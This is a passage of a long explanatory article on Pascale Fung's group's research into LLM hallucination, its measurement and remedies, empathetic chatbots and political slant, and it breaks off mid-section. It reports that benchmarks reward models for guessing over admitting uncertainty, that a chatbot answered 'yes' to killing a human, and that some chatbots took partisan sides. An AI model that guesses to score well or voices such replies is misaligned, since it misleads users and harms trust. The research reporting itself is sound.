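# Pascale Fung on hallucination, factuality and responsible AI

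## Defining and measuring hallucination

Pascale Fung is a computer scientist who works on speech and language technology and, more recently, on making the programs behind chatbots reliable. Fung took a doctorate at Columbia University, worked at AT&T Bell Labs, BBN and laboratories in France and Japan, and is a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where Fung directed the Centre for AI Research (CAiRE) from 2018 to 2024. Fung has held two separate roles at Meta. HKUST's *Professor Pascale Fung* lists a consultancy on responsible AI at Meta in 2022, followed by a visiting post at Google in 2023. Fung was later senior director of AI research at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, and was publishing papers from there by April 2025. Fung now lists the FAIR post as a former one and lists a current role as co-founder and chief research and innovation officer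 of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence).

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A large language model (LLM) can write fluently about things for which it has no support, and researchers call such output hallucination. What counts as support has changed over the years, partly in papers from Fung's group, most of which had students or colleagues as first authors.

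### Contradicted or merely unsupported

The group's main attempt to fix the vocabulary is a long review of other people's research. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Fung is the last of the thirteen authors. They posted the survey in February 2022, published it in 2023 and updated its section on LLMs in January 2024. (It also sorts the causes and remedies that researchers had proposed by then.)

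The "source" depends on the task. It is the article for a summary, the table of statistics for a program that writes match reports, and the conversation so far, sometimes with background text, for a chatbot. The survey's example is a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. One machine-written summary reads "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. According to another generated sentence, China is already running trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. This is an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't mention China, so the sentence can't be confirmed or rejected from the article alone. It may well be true. Ji and colleagues accept that a true addition can make a text more informative,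 though most researchers are wary of such additions because nobody has checked them. How much added material is acceptable also depends on the task. A summary should add nothing, but a chatbot would be dull if it never went beyond its source.

The survey distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world, though people often use the two words interchangeably. If the news item had misprinted the year as 2021, a summary that repeated 2021 would be faithful but not factual. Some earlier researchers used the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

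This approach requires a source. Someone who types only a question into ChatGPT doesn't supply one, so in the LLM section Ji and colleagues widen the definition of hallucination to include departures from world knowledge as well as from the input. They add that hallucinations in LLMs tend to be extrinsic.

Counting world knowledge as a source blurs the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Suppose a chatbot, with no article attached, wrongly gives 2021 as the year of the first Ebola vaccine. Under the survey's general definition, the error can only be extrinsic, because nothing in the input contradicts the answer. If world knowledge counts as a source, the same answer contradicts a source, which makes it intrinsic. The problem already appears in the survey's general part, which notes that research on question answering mostly concerns "intrinsic" errors, with world knowledge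 as the source.

In *HalluLens*, a benchmark paper with Fung again as last author, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to fix this by defining each type of hallucination against a different source. Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input context, and extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data. They exclude truth about the world from the definition and treat it as a separate problem, factuality.

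In their first example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true. Describing the book collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is an extrinsic hallucination. They argue that the distinction matters in practice because hallucinations and factual errors have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it documents to consult can improve factuality.

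This is cleaner but has drawbacks. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they need a substitute for that data to apply the definition (Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia). A falsehood that the training data supports no longer counts as a hallucination, which helps an engineer looking for the cause but does little for the person who received the wrong answer. The line between the types is also still a bit unclear, because the wording for intrinsic hallucination includes claims that the input merely fails to support, such as the China sentence in the old example. Other researchers have still taken up the scheme. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the new split and uses the HalluLens tasks for extrinsic hallucination.

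The word "hallucination" itself invites an objection. Ji and colleagues quote a psychological definition that begins with "a percept, experienced by a waking individual". A text generator has no percepts. The word suggests a mind that has briefly lost its grip, when the program is predicting plausible text just as it does when the text happens to be right. The survey's reason for keeping the term is resemblance: a hallucination feels real to the person having it, and hallucinated text reads as though it rested on something real, so that both are hard to catch at first glance. That is a comparison about the reader's experience, and it seems fair as long as nobody draws conclusions from it about the machine. (In computer vision, where the term appeared earlier, it was a compliment. It meant filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen an image.)

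### How to measure it

A careful reader can find the hallucinations in a single summary by comparing it with the source article. Checking thousands of outputs requires a procedure, and every procedure that Ji and colleagues review misses something.

The easiest method is to count shared words. ROUGE and BLEU, the traditional scores for summaries and translations, compare the output with a reference text, and some later variants compare it with the source. The earlier Ebola sentence would score highly because seven of its eight words appear in the source, even though the eighth is the wrong year. An accurate paraphrase in different words would score lower. The survey cites a finding that summarisation systems ranked as leading by scores of this kind had hallucinated content in 25% of their summaries.

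Fact extraction narrows the comparison to triples of subject, relation and object, which a model extracts from the sentences. It can catch a wrong year, for example, when the output contains (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961) and the reference contains (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963). But facts that the extractor garbles or skips are not compared properly.

Question-answering metrics also check the output against the source, but indirectly. One model reads the output and writes questions with their answers, such as "When did regulators approve the vaccine?" and "2021". Another model answers the same questions from the source and gets "2019". The score depends on how well the answers match. Either model can make mistakes, and the date goes unchecked if no question asks about it.

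Entailment tests use a model that classifies a hypothesis as "true", "false" or "undetermined" given a premise. The source is the premise, the output is the hypothesis, and the probability of "true" is the faithfulness score. These tests handle rewording better than the methods above. But given the premise "Putin is president", the model may label "Putin is U.S. president" as "undetermined" or even "true", although nothing in the premise supports "U.S.". Ready-made entailment models also transfer poorly to summaries, and a label for a whole sentence doesn't identify which words are wrong.

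A related method compares how well two language models predict each word, one trained only on target texts and the other also given the source. If the model without the source predicts a word better (has the lower loss on it), the word counts as hallucinated, and the score is the number of such words divided by the length of the text. The method assumes that a source always makes supported words easier to predict, but for words like "the" and "of", which model does better must be close to chance.

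People still do much of the judging, either by rating an output on a scale or by comparing it with another text. The weakness of this method is that studies ask raters different questions. Ji and colleagues list studies that asked about faithfulness, factual consistency, fidelity, factualness and correctness, and under some of the broader labels raters also mark an output down for omissions. Two human scores may therefore measure different things even when both are called hallucination scores.

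When an LLM answers from memory, there may be no source or reference to compare with, and many companies hide the word probabilities that could reveal uncertainty. The usual workaround is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and check whether the answers agree. Ji and colleagues consider this more reliable than estimating uncertainty from the probabilities, but less reliable than checking against a reference. The test can miss errors that a model makes consistently. The survey quotes GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, answering a question about cold weather with the statement that global warming "is a hoax". If a model has firmly absorbed a misconception like this, every answer will probably repeat it.

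### ChatGPT in 2023

The group published a broad evaluation of ChatGPT within about ten weeks of its release by OpenAI in late 2022. In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) tested it on 23 public datasets covering 8 types of language task, plus a multimodal dataset of their own. On most tasks, ChatGPT beat earlier LLMs that were given no examples, and on some it beat models fine-tuned for the task. It understood languages in non-Latin scripts better than it wrote them.

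ChatGPT averaged 63.41% accuracy across ten categories of logical, non-textual and commonsense reasoning, and the paper called it an unreliable reasoner. It was better at deduction (working out what follows from given premises) than at induction (finding the rule behind a set of cases). The paper also found that ChatGPT produced more extrinsic hallucinations. These came from its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training, because it had no external knowledge base to consult.

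Users could improve the output by giving further instructions. Over several turns, summaries gained 8% on ROUGE-1 and translations gained 2% on ChrF++. Both scores measure overlap with a reference text, ROUGE-1 mainly in words and ChrF++ mainly in short runs of characters. The output therefore moved closer to the reference, but it may not have contained less invented material.

The group used small samples from each dataset, so the scores are imprecise. A score of 63% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way with 30 questions, and about 9 with 100. An average over ten categories is more reliable than the score for any one of them, and a gap of a few points between two categories is little evidence of a real difference. OpenAI also kept changing the model it offered as ChatGPT, and outsiders could not keep the old version to rerun the tests. The results still show that the ChatGPT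 of early 2023 made errors of these kinds often enough to appear in modest samples, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for any later version.

### The HalluLens results

Tests also become outdated when their questions leak into training data. HalluLens addresses this by generating new questions for each evaluation, and scores on its short-answer task still varied by only about one percentage point between runs. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on three new tasks, all of which measure extrinsic hallucination.

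PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". An LLM writes them from Wikipedia pages presumed to be in the models' training data, drawn equally from ten levels of obscurity. LongWiki has 250 prompts that each require an answer of at least a paragraph. An LLM then splits each answer into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. NonExistentRefusal tests models on nearly 10,000 things that do not exist, such as an animal named "Penapis lusitanica", and measures how often a model responds as if they were real.

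| Model | Short questions: declined | Short questions: wrong when it answered | Short questions: correct overall | Long answers: claims supported | Invented things: accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
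| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

The three columns for short questions are consistent with one another. If a model declines a share *r* of the questions and errs on a share *h* of those it answers, it correctly answers a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*) of all the questions. For GPT-4o that is 0.959 × 0.548, or 52.6%. Llama-3.1-405B has the lowest error rate of all 13 models when it answers, but it achieves this by declining more than half of the questions, all of which it should be able to answer. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4o gives about 43 wrong answers and Llama about 12, but GPT-4o also gives 21 more right ones, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

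The grading deserves some suspicion because LLMs did it. A Llama model judged the short answers, and the authors found it to be about 96% accurate. For the long answers, Llama-3.1-405B both extracted and verified the claims, including those in its own answers. GPT-4o still scored highest on the long answers, so any favouritism did not decide first place.

Bang and colleagues recommend three existing tests for intrinsic hallucination. On one of them, a leaderboard for news summaries, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% in December 2024. The same model erred in 45% of its short answers, so a hallucination rate means very little unless the task is also given.

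### Rates in 2026

A similar current test to PreciseWikiQA is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 questions in six domains and penalises wrong guesses. Its hallucination rate has a different denominator. It is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. When the HalluLens results for short questions are recalculated this way, GPT-4o's rate rises from 45% to about 91% and Llama-3.1-405B's falls from 27% to about 17%.

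In spring 2026 the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy at 57%. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reported that by June the rates ranged from 28% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 48% and GPT-5.5 at 86%. The most accurate model of the spring was thus among the least likely to admit not knowing an answer. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 of the test for a Google model that was still unreleased, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If version 1.1 calculates the rate as before, that model answers at most 2 or 3 questions in 100 incorrectly, compared with roughly 37 for GPT-5.5.

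Much of that difference probably comes from training models to decline to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies the same ratio to questions beyond the models' knowledge and finds 98–99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its mini version, compared with 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models.

Declining to answer helps less when the error is a detail inside a longer piece of work. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on writing code and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.6%. In *HalluHard* (2026), a set of 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by only about half, from about 60% of cases to more than 30%. Both tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may have fallen since.

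## Reducing false statements in text, dialogue and answers

Fung co-authored five papers from 2022 to 2025 that each try to reduce hallucination in a different way. The causes and remedies in the group's survey are useful for classifying them.

### Causes and their remedies

Some hallucination starts in the training data. Ji and colleagues give the example of WIKIBIO, a dataset for teaching models to write short biographies. Each input is the fact box from a Wikipedia page, and the target is the first sentence of the article. In 62% of cases that sentence contains something the box doesn't, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add information that isn't in its input. To fix this, people can write or trim the targets, or an automatic method can score every pair and drop the worst ones, although dropping a pair also discards the parts that were fine. In conversation some mismatch is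 unavoidable, because a good reply often contains a new fact or an opinion.

Randomness in choosing words is another cause of hallucination. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate decoding rule picks one. Picking at random among the likely tokens makes the text more varied, but more varied text tends to contain more hallucination. Reducing the randomness helps but makes the text duller.

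Errors can also build up as the text gets longer. The model is trained to predict each token from a correct, human-written beginning, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it (researchers call this exposure bias). One remedy is reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole output instead of one word at a time, but getting it to converge is hard. Another is to correct the text afterwards, which tends to leave it ungrammatical.

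A model may rely more on its parametric knowledge than on the document it is supposed to follow. Researchers respond by changing the model to give the source more weight, or by supplying retrieved text or a knowledge graph. The added material then has to fit with the rest of the input, which is awkward when a graph is added to a dialogue.

### Factual-nucleus sampling and TopicPrefix

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), at HKUST and the chip company NVIDIA, worked on both decoding and training in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They studied models that continue a prompt with no source document to be faithful to.

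They first needed a test. FactualityPrompts has 8,000 true and 8,000 false claims, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath". They come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The model continues each claim, and a filter removes sentences that have no named entity (a person, place, date and so on), use the first person or ask a question. Two scores then compare the rest with Wikipedia:

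- Named-entity error is the number of named entities that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, divided by the number of all named entities in the output.
- The entailment ratio is the share of outputs that an entailment model judges to follow from the most similar sentences in the article. "Undetermined" counts as a failure.

The usual decoding rule for open-ended text is nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*, often 0.9, and draws one of them at random. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It makes fewer factual errors but repeats itself. Given a prompt about a Leonardo DiCaprio film, NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding wrote "The film was shot in the town of Endora, Iowa" over and over.

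Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but "a Lutheran minister" can be, and was. (The model produced that sentence with greedy decoding, so less randomness would not have prevented it.) Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. For the token in position *t* of a sentence, the threshold is

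p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where λ sets how fast the threshold falls and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first three thresholds are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The eleventh is about 0.314, and from the twelfth token the floor of 0.3 applies. At that point any token with a probability of at least 0.3 that leads the list is chosen outright, so there is little randomness left. The threshold returns to 0.9 at the start of the next sentence. Without this reset, repetition in one comparison was 30.7% instead of 10.3%.

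Training on long documents usually means cutting them into pieces, and a sentence like "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" doesn't identify the person if the piece leaves out his name. One training change, TopicPrefix, puts the title of the Wikipedia page, here "Barack Obama", in front of every sentence. Another, the sentence-completion loss, ignores prediction errors in the first half of each sentence so that training concentrates on the second half, where the facts usually are.

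The results for the true prompts are below. Diversity is the number of distinct four-token sequences relative to length, across ten outputs per prompt.

| Model and further training | Decoding | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, none | Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion, none | Nucleus | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| 1.3 billion, none | Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 |
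| 1.3 billion, plain Wikipedia | Nucleus | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.85 |
| 1.3 billion, new training | Nucleus | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| 1.3 billion, new training | Factual-nucleus | 23.6% | 17.4% | 0.38 |
| 530 billion, none | Nucleus | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| 530 billion, new training | Nucleus | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 |
| 530 billion, new training | Factual-nucleus | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.33 |

The new sampling rule closes most of the gap in error between nucleus and greedy decoding while keeping far more diversity than greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues also tried simply lowering *p* throughout, but at equal diversity the new rule always had the lower error.

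The training alone seems to offer the better trade-off, though. For the large model, it cuts the error from 33.3% to 18.3% and diversity from 0.90 to 0.68. Adding the new sampling lowers the error by less than four more points and halves the remaining diversity. Most of the improvement from training probably comes from TopicPrefix. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 prompts, the sentence-completion loss alone did no better than further training on plain Wikipedia, which barely helped.

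The metric behind these numbers can err in both directions. It counts a true name as an error if the relevant Wikipedia page doesn't contain it, so a model can improve its score by sticking to the sort of names that the page contains. Putting the page title in front of every training sentence could well encourage this. The metric also accepts real names in false statements. When Lee and colleagues gave the improved 530-billion-parameter model the false prompt that *Modern Family* is solely a Dutch sitcom, it continued as if this were true, inventing a Dutch premiere and listing several real cast members in each other's roles. The cast members' names would presumably pass the named-entity check.

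The paper compares its metrics with human judgment on 200 outputs. For named-entity error, the correlation with an "expert" rater's judgments was −0.77, which looks strong, but the expert was one of the paper's authors. The correlation with the majority view of this author and two paid raters was weaker, at −0.46. I think the table is good evidence about which settings are better, but weak evidence about how many statements are false.

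### Grounding in a graph or in documents

Lee and colleagues' models write from memory. Two other systems from the group supply evidence instead, and try to make the model use it.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, built a chatbot that draws on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as (X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer). Ziwei Ji, the first author, also led the survey. RHO works in four steps:

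1. It writes the relevant triples out as text and puts them before the conversation.
2. It links each mention of an entity or relation in the conversation to the graph, and adds the graph's numerical representation of that item to the representation of the words.
3. It adds a weighted mix of all the relevant triples, giving more weight to those closest in meaning to the word. This lets the model combine several facts.
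4. It generates several candidate replies. A second model estimates how well each one fits a path through the graph, and RHO outputs the best.

The test used OpenDialKG, a set of conversations that people annotated with paths through a graph. Raters judged 100 replies per system and found 81.67% of RHO's replies faithful, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier system. Part of this gain comes from a better base model, since the earlier method reached 75% with the same base model. The final re-ranking step added only one point, too small a difference to mean much with 100 replies. The paper's headline gain of 17.54% is a relative improvement on an automatic question-answering metric, from 40.83 to 47.99.

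RHO fails when the graph lacks the answer. When asked for the genre of the film *Windtalkers*, with only the fact that Nicolas Cage starred in it, RHO called it science fiction. The human reply in the dataset said "thriller", which the graph doesn't support either. This is also an example of the survey's first cause of hallucination, training data that teaches the model to fill gaps. None of RHO's four steps would catch a wrong triple, because they all treat the graph as true.

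Documents cover more ground than a graph but are harder to use, since a long answer may draw on several that overlap or disagree. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, put a reading step between search and writing. A retriever first finds Wikipedia passages for the question. A reader, which the authors had trained on six question-answering datasets, then scores each sentence for how likely it is to contain the answer. Finally, a generator writes the answer and mixes two probabilities for each word *w*:

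P(w) = g × G(w) + (1 − g) × E(w)

G is the generator's probability, E is higher for words from sentences that the reader scored highly, and the model recomputes *g* for each word. When *g* is low, the system mostly copies from the evidence. Su and colleagues also pre-trained it to restore masked words in a million Wikipedia sentences with the help of retrieved passages, so that it would learn to use retrieved text.

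They tested it on ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with answers of about 130 words, and on MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into Bing. On MS MARCO it beat the strongest rival by only 0.08 points on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score. But when raters compared answers to 50 of the questions, they preferred its factual correctness in 62% of cases and the rival's in 4%, with the rest tied. The raters agreed only moderately, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

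The system depends heavily on the search. When it was given random Wikipedia passages, its ROUGE-L score on MS MARCO fell from 24.72 to 22.84, below the 23.26 of a plain model with no passages. The system can also make mistakes when the search finds good evidence. In one case, the retrieved passage described the Dow Jones Industrial Average as the second-oldest US market index, but the answer called it the oldest of the Dow averages.

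### Self-reflection without outside evidence

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, tested how much a model can improve on its own when answering medical questions. The model first writes background knowledge about the question. A scorer then measures how probable that text is, token by token, given the question and a few examples of factual writing. If the score is too low, a prompt gives the model the score and asks for a more factual version. The model then answers from the final version, and a second score measures whether the answer is consistent with it. A last check compares the answer with the question, and if they match poorly, the process starts again from the beginning. Each loop generally runs at most three times.

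The automatic scores improved on all five datasets, in some cases a lot. Human raters saw a smaller change on PubMedQA, a set of questions from the titles of medical papers. The share of factually inconsistent sentences fell from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna, a small open model, and from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT. The paper describes samples of 50 answers. Even with 300 sentences per system, each rate would have a margin of error of about three points, so the human results are compatible with no improvement in factual accuracy.

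A more basic problem is that a misconception the model has learned will score as probable, and the consistency check will then ensure that the answer agrees with it.

In one example that the paper presents as a success, ChatGPT was asked whether the shape of a blockage in the carotid artery can show if it is a loose clot or built-up plaque. It first replied that it "couldn't find any evidence" for this. After the loop, it answered that according to recent studies shape analysis can play a significant role, but it didn't name any. The reference answer was yes, so this counted as an improvement. But the model had not looked anything up between the two answers, and a reader could not tell the second one from a confident mistake.

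Later evidence on self-correction is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tested a simpler method, a single prompt to review the reasoning, on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on one dataset but fell on two others, from 91.4% to 90.6% and from 70.8% to 69.0%.

### Uncertainty and the reward for guessing

The most recent of the five papers, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), takes nearly the opposite approach and tries to make a model sound less sure. It distinguishes semantic uncertainty, which is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it gets the same question several times, from verbal uncertainty, which is how much doubt the wording conveys. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" conveys more doubt than "Bournemouth". Ideally the two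 kinds of uncertainty would rise and fall together, but in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, their average correlation across three sets of trivia questions was only 0.34.

The researchers found that they could directly adjust how much the model hedges. They recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on questions it answered with doubt and on questions it answered firmly, then averaged each set. Subtracting the firm average from the doubtful one gives a direction. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model hedge more, and subtracting it makes the model hedge less. Their method adds it only where a detector flags a likely hallucination, in proportion to how far semantic uncertainty exceeds verbal uncertainty.

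For the same Llama model, wrong answers in a confident tone fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all questions. The paper presents this as an alternative to simply refusing, but the other figures suggest that it is mostly refusing. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and wrong answers of any kind fell to 25.7%. So about two-thirds of the reduction came from questions that the model no longer answered wrongly, and the other third from wrong answers that it now hedged. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. A random direction also helped, but much less, so the paper's direction does seem to capture something real. The tests covered only short answers, and the method would miss consistent errors, as would any check based on repeated answers.

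*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate somewhat even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination persists because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as some exams do for students. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can only help, so a model that admits uncertainty can score lower than one that guesses. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a one-point penalty.

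The ranking of the two Llama models depends on the scoring. With a penalty of *k* points for each wrong answer, the original model scores 48.5 − 32.4*k* per 100 questions and the adjusted one scores 46.4 − 25.7*k*, so the adjusted model scores higher once *k* is above about 0.31. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers in this way, because they think extra hallucination tests won't outweigh the leaderboards that developers already compete on.

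Their argument also applies to the self-reflection loop, which got credit for turning a statement of ignorance into a claim. It applies to RHO and Read before Generate only where the evidence is insufficient, as with *Windtalkers*, since word-overlap scores give neither system credit for declining to answer. Misreading "second-oldest" as "oldest" is a different kind of error, and changing how guesses are scored would not obviously fix it. The argument is least relevant to factual-nucleus sampling, where the model is continuing a text and has no question to decline.

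## Handling emotion, political slant and moral disagreement

The methods described so far all check statements against evidence. This helps little when someone tells a chatbot about losing a job, or when a news summary favours one party even though every sentence in it is true. Fung's group also worked on cases like these, where much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success.

### Empathetic chatbots

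Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *CAiRE*, built a chatbot that should pick up how a person feels and reply accordingly. They started from GPT, an early OpenAI language model that had learned from over 7,000 unpublished books, and trained it further on small talk. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. Each conversation has one of 32 emotion labels, which the model gets in training but not in testing. The fine-tuning had three objectives:

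- predict the listener's real reply, word by word
- tell the real reply from one that belongs to another conversation
- name the speaker's emotion

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three errors. The predicted emotion isn't an input to the reply, so learning to predict it can only help the reply indirectly, through the network that all three tasks share.

CAiRE named the right emotion in 51.6% of cases, compared with about 3% for random guessing. It also predicted the human replies better than earlier systems, with a perplexity of 13.32 against 19.05 for the best of them (lower is better). But the paper doesn't test the objectives separately. Among the older systems, one with an added emotion-naming task had a worse perplexity than one with plain fine-tuning, 24.07 against 21.24. CAiRE's gain may therefore come mostly from a better starting model.

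The paper has no human ratings of empathy, but the group's other system from that year was rated for it. *MoEL* (Mixture of Empathetic Listeners), by Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), has a separate decoder, or "listener", for each of the 32 emotions, plus one that all emotions share. The model estimates the probability of each emotion and uses these probabilities to weight the listeners' outputs, so here the detected emotion directly shapes the reply. When single listeners responded to a speaker who described trying to cheer up a friend's baby who had scraped his knee, the "caring" one wrote "that was really nice of you" and the "terrified" one wrote "that must have been so scary".

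Raters gave MoEL 3.44 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.32 for a plain model trained on the same conversations and 3.93 for the human replies. In direct comparisons, raters preferred MoEL to the plain model by 37.3% to 18.7%, but preferred it to a model trained to name emotions, as CAiRE was, by only 36.7% to 32.6%. MoEL had the highest empathy rating of the three models but the lowest BLEU score, so CAiRE's good BLEU score is weak evidence of empathy.

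Recognising an emotion and replying well are separate abilities, and a model can label an emotion correctly but still reply badly. MoEL's top prediction of the emotion was correct only 38% of the time, partly because labels such as "annoyed", "angry" and "furious" occur in similar conversations. Many of these errors are probably harmless, because a reply that suits an annoyed person will often suit a furious one.

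Neither paper tests whether the system feels anything, and the replies can't settle it. The models write "i am so sorry" because people wrote such things in the training conversations. More than 500 people used CAiRE in the first week after its public release, and some reported unethical dialogues. When asked "Would you kill a human?", it could answer "yes, I want!", which is no better evidence of a wish to kill than "i am so sorry" is of sorrow. The group let users type in the reply CAiRE should have given and trained it on these corrections. Lin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced unethical replies, but they give no figure, and the approach presumably works best on the kinds of failure users have already found.

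People can come to rely on a chatbot for support whether or not it feels anything. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, which had not been set up to give emotional support, for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because the topics were assigned at random, it is reasonable to attribute the shift to the conversations, although participants' reported preferences may differ from whom they actually turn to.

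### Chatbots in political conversation

Mirroring the user's feelings works badly in politics. When a prompt mentioned news that Alaska voters would vote for Trump, an empathetic chatbot from the group replied, "That's awful. I hope they do. What happened?" It was one of six in Bang, Lee and colleagues (2021), *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots*. Developers at the time mostly had their chatbots change the subject when politics came up, which is safe but dull. Bang and colleagues wanted chatbots to have what they called political prudence, the ability to discuss politics without being offensive or taking sides.

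They filled templates with the names of 50 well-known US politicians, divisive topics such as abortion, and political beliefs. This gave 458 neutral prompts ("Let's talk about" a politician) and 545 biased ones (the politician "has done the best job"). One classifier then judged whether each reply was written in a hyper-partisan style and another whether it was offensive. For the biased prompts, an entailment model also checked whether the reply agreed or disagreed with the user, and either one counted as slant. These are the results for the biased prompts:

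| Chatbot | Hyper-partisan | Offensive | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 73.8% | 30.8% | 69.3% |
| EmpatheticBot | 68.4% | 8.6% | 34.5% |
| PersonaChat | 76.2% | 8.6% | 30.7% |
| AdapterWiki | 38.9% | 11.6% | 20.2% |
| Blenderbot | 47.9% | 7.5% | 16.6% |
| Blenderbot+Fact | 16.2% | 2.2% | 8.8% |

PersonaChat is seldom offensive but has the most partisan style of all, so a filter for toxic language would miss most of the problem. The winner, Blenderbot+Fact, is the group's own modification of Blenderbot. When it detects a political topic, it replaces the reply with text from Wikipedia. (The detector missed about 15% of the test prompts.)

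The test rather favours this design because the style classifier was trained on news articles, and encyclopedia prose is very different from partisan articles. Blenderbot+Fact answered the Alaska prompt with the date of the 2016 presidential election and the fact that it was the 58th, which is neutral mainly because it doesn't respond to what the user said. The slant measure has a similar problem, since it penalises a chatbot for disagreeing with the user even when the chatbot is correcting a false claim.

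Human raters found the Wikipedia replies more engaging than Blenderbot's own in 61.7% of 60 comparisons, and more engaging than PersonaChat's in 75%. The first result is barely distinguishable from an even split, if at all. The raters also tended to find the Wikipedia replies less human.

### Neutral summaries of slanted news

A news summary has to use what the outlets reported, whereas a chatbot can draw on an encyclopedia instead. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) had a model write one neutral summary from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing report of the same event. They took 3,564 such sets of US reports from the website AllSides and used the neutral summaries written by its staff as the targets.

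The aim is to reduce framing bias, the slant that comes from the choice of facts and wording even when each statement is true. It can be lexical, as when one outlet calls a man who was shot a "protester" and another calls him a "victim". It can also be informational. When outlets reported that Trump had put military aid to Ukraine on hold, only the right-wing headline included the administration's claim that corruption was the reason.

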